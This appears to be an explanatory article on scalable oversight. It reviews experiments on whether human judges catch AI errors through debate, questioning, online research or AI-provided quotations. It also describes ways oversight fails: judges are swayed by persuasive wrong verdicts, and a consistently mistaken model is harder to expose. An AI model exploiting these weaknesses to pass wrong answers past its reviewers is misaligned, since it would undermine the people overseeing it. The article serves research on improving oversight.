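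### When believing the adviser works better

Someone who believed every consultant in these experiments would be right 50% of the time, so a judge who scores 74% clearly improves on that. Real AI systems are wrong less often. If a system is right on 90% of questions, a judge has to score above 90% to do better than *deference*, the strategy of accepting every answer without checking it.

The figures from Michael and colleagues show how much the conclusion depends on the consultant's reliability. Their judges were right 74% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the human consultant argued for the wrong answer. If half the consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. The table shows what would happen if these two rates stayed the same with a more reliable consultant and judges still scored 84% in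 debates.

| Adviser is right | Accept every answer | Question one adviser | Hear a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 85% | 84% |

When the adviser is wrong half the time, debate looks much better than consultancy, and both look much better than deference. When the adviser is right 90% of the time, deference does best, followed by consultancy and then debate. Questioning the adviser stops being worthwhile once the adviser is right more than about 83% of the time.

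In practice, judges who knew that an adviser was usually right would probably reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones.

Accepting every answer the model gives is only a minimum standard, since a reviewer who does this catches no wrong answers. A company might reasonably reject a few more right answers to catch a dangerous wrong one. But if the aim is to produce correct labels for training a model, a review process that is less accurate than the model adds more errors than it removes.

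### Answering what you know

An early experiment seemed to show that people could do better by chatting with a model than by simply accepting its answers. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams, and others about long stories that they had only five minutes to look at. On both kinds, people who could talk to an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than people did unaided.

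Only five people did each task, and the researchers left out the best performer on each. Those two had outperformed the model without help, so they did not represent people who know less than the system they are checking.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Wrong answers followed longer conversations on average, the opposite of what one might expect if cross-examining the model had exposed its errors.

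Recchia and colleagues suggest that people mostly answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person finds no flaws in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the other 60 from four choices. Alone, they would get about 55 right. If the model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't, it would answer 39 of the other 60 correctly. By accepting its answers to those 60, the person would get 79 right.

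The reanalysis does not prove that people did this. They may also have sent more messages about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong. On the story questions, the number of messages was not linked to accuracy, so the gain there needs another explanation. If the suggestion is right, the benefit on exam questions will shrink as models learn what only people know now.

### Four questions outside the judge's knowledge

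For their first study, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person one two-choice question per subject. The model, a version of GPT-3.5, had correctly answered three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

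Participants first gave their own answer, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using other sources. They spent about seven minutes on each question. The instructions included tactics that had seemed useful in Bowman's experiment, such as restarting the conversation and asking again to see whether the model contradicted itself.

Accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. Simple deference would have scored 75%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

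The model answered 192 of the 768 questions wrong, and participants answered 72 of those correctly, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, or 18%. Participants were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, but they rejected more right answers in total because there were three times as many.

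Some of the 72 successes were not real catches. In 20 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked. Four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from its replies to different questions, or both. A model that makes the same mistake consistently would be harder to catch this way.

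### Arguments for both answers

Before questioning the model, half of the participants also read an argument it had written for each answer. This simple one-round debate was intended to make people consider that the model's preferred answer might be wrong. This group ended at 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

On the questions the model got wrong, however, the arguments clearly raised accuracy. If the whole four-point difference came from that quarter of the questions, people who read the arguments caught about 16 percentage points more of the model's errors. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so another study should confirm it. They note that an earlier study with AI judges found a similar pattern.

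But people who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate on average. The model was usually right, so doubting it more led people to give many of its right answers too low a probability.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a £6 bonus if an AI system that imitated their style of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate on other questions. The offer had no significant effect on the participants' answers. Nobody met the target, though one participant's conversations raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%. Paying for each right answer would have tested more directly whether people were trying hard enough.

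### Twenty minutes of online research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them use the internet. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for at least $17.50 a question. For each question, the freelancers stated how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time.

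One question asked which of two Lojban sentences, differing in only one word, meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the first, explaining that the word in that sentence meant "cry" and the word in the second meant "scream". A freelancer who knew no Lojban could look up both words.

Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Subject experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

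As the freelancers did their research, they became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. A wrong answer usually includes many true statements, and verifying each one can make the conclusion seem more reliable. In the Lojban example, GPT-4 also translated the opening words, "At the funeral, I". Both sentences began with these words, so checking the translation could not help anyone choose between the sentences, but it could still make GPT-4 seem trustworthy.

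The study cannot show that seeing GPT-4's answer caused the misplaced confidence. If a question is misleading, a person who researches it independently may also become more confident in the wrong answer. A fair test would randomly assign some people to do their research before they see the AI's answer.

The researchers had ten people answer the questions using only online research, but did not assign them to this group at random. The group averaged 73%, about the same as the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, but individual scores varied much more. Two people scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, which would bring their scores closer to GPT-4's own 75%, but ten people are too few to be sure.

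Bonuses did not seem to solve the problem either. The last 39 freelancers could earn an extra $15 for each right answer on most of the questions. Those without the research list scored 74%, the same as earlier freelancers without it, and research still raised confidence in wrong answers. The researchers changed the instructions at the same time, so the effect of the bonus can't be separated from the effect of the new instructions.

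### Search results, quotations and verdicts

People may judge AI answers better if they see the evidence an AI system has found but not its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Online workers judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the correct verdicts.

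The researchers built an AI checker that searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual workers without AI help were right 75.1% of the time.

The researchers compared ten groups of about 70 workers each to find out which parts of the checker's output were useful. One group had no AI help, and the other nine saw different parts of the output. All ten groups could search the web. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence and was right 60.5% of the time. The table compares eight of the nine kinds of help with the group that had no AI help.

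| Help from the AI checker | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, without a verdict | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Verdict alone | Higher | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
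| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Debate: full arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Search results with selected quotations were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the checker was right, workers who saw the quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for those without help. When the checker was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

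Adding the reasoning and verdict made the help more persuasive, whether the checker was right or wrong. Accuracy rose to 86% when the checker was right. The overall score of 69.8% implies that accuracy fell to about 45% when the checker was wrong, 16 points below the group with no help. Neither warning that the verdict might be incorrect nor showing the checker's confidence prevented this, although the confidence was low for all of these sentences.

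The quotations may have worked because people had to draw their own conclusions from them. Some of what the checker found may have been useful even when its verdict was wrong. The software also made sure that the quotations were genuine, as it did in the debates about stories.

Debate helped much less in Jain and colleagues' study than in Khan and colleagues' study. Khan's judges could not read the story and depended on the debaters for evidence, whereas Jain's workers could look things up. Jain and colleagues also had not trained the checker to argue both sides, and their debates were twice as long as any other kind of help, so workers may have ignored them.

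Offering workers a bonus of an hour's pay for getting at least 80% of their verdicts right did not significantly raise overall accuracy. Workers who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse when the checker was wrong. The bonus seemed to help workers without AI help on the sentences that the checker got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61% to 67%, but the evidence was weak.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

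None of this help made people more accurate than the checker across all 1,918 sentences. Jain and colleagues did better than the checker alone by accepting its verdict when it was confident and asking several unaided workers about the other 280 sentences. The workers' majority verdict was right on 71.3% of those, about 11 points more than the checker. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

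Combined accuracy rose again, to 91.3%, when workers saw the search results and quotations. Practice may have contributed, because these workers came from a pool that included people from the earlier rounds. In a later round, unaided workers scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%, which suggests that practice did help. The quotations no longer gave workers a clear advantage in that round. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing workers the checker's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences to 70.0%.

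Sorting by confidence also leaves many errors unchecked. The AI checker was wrong about roughly 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 sent to people. The system accepted the checker's verdict on the other 125 without human review because its confidence was high enough.
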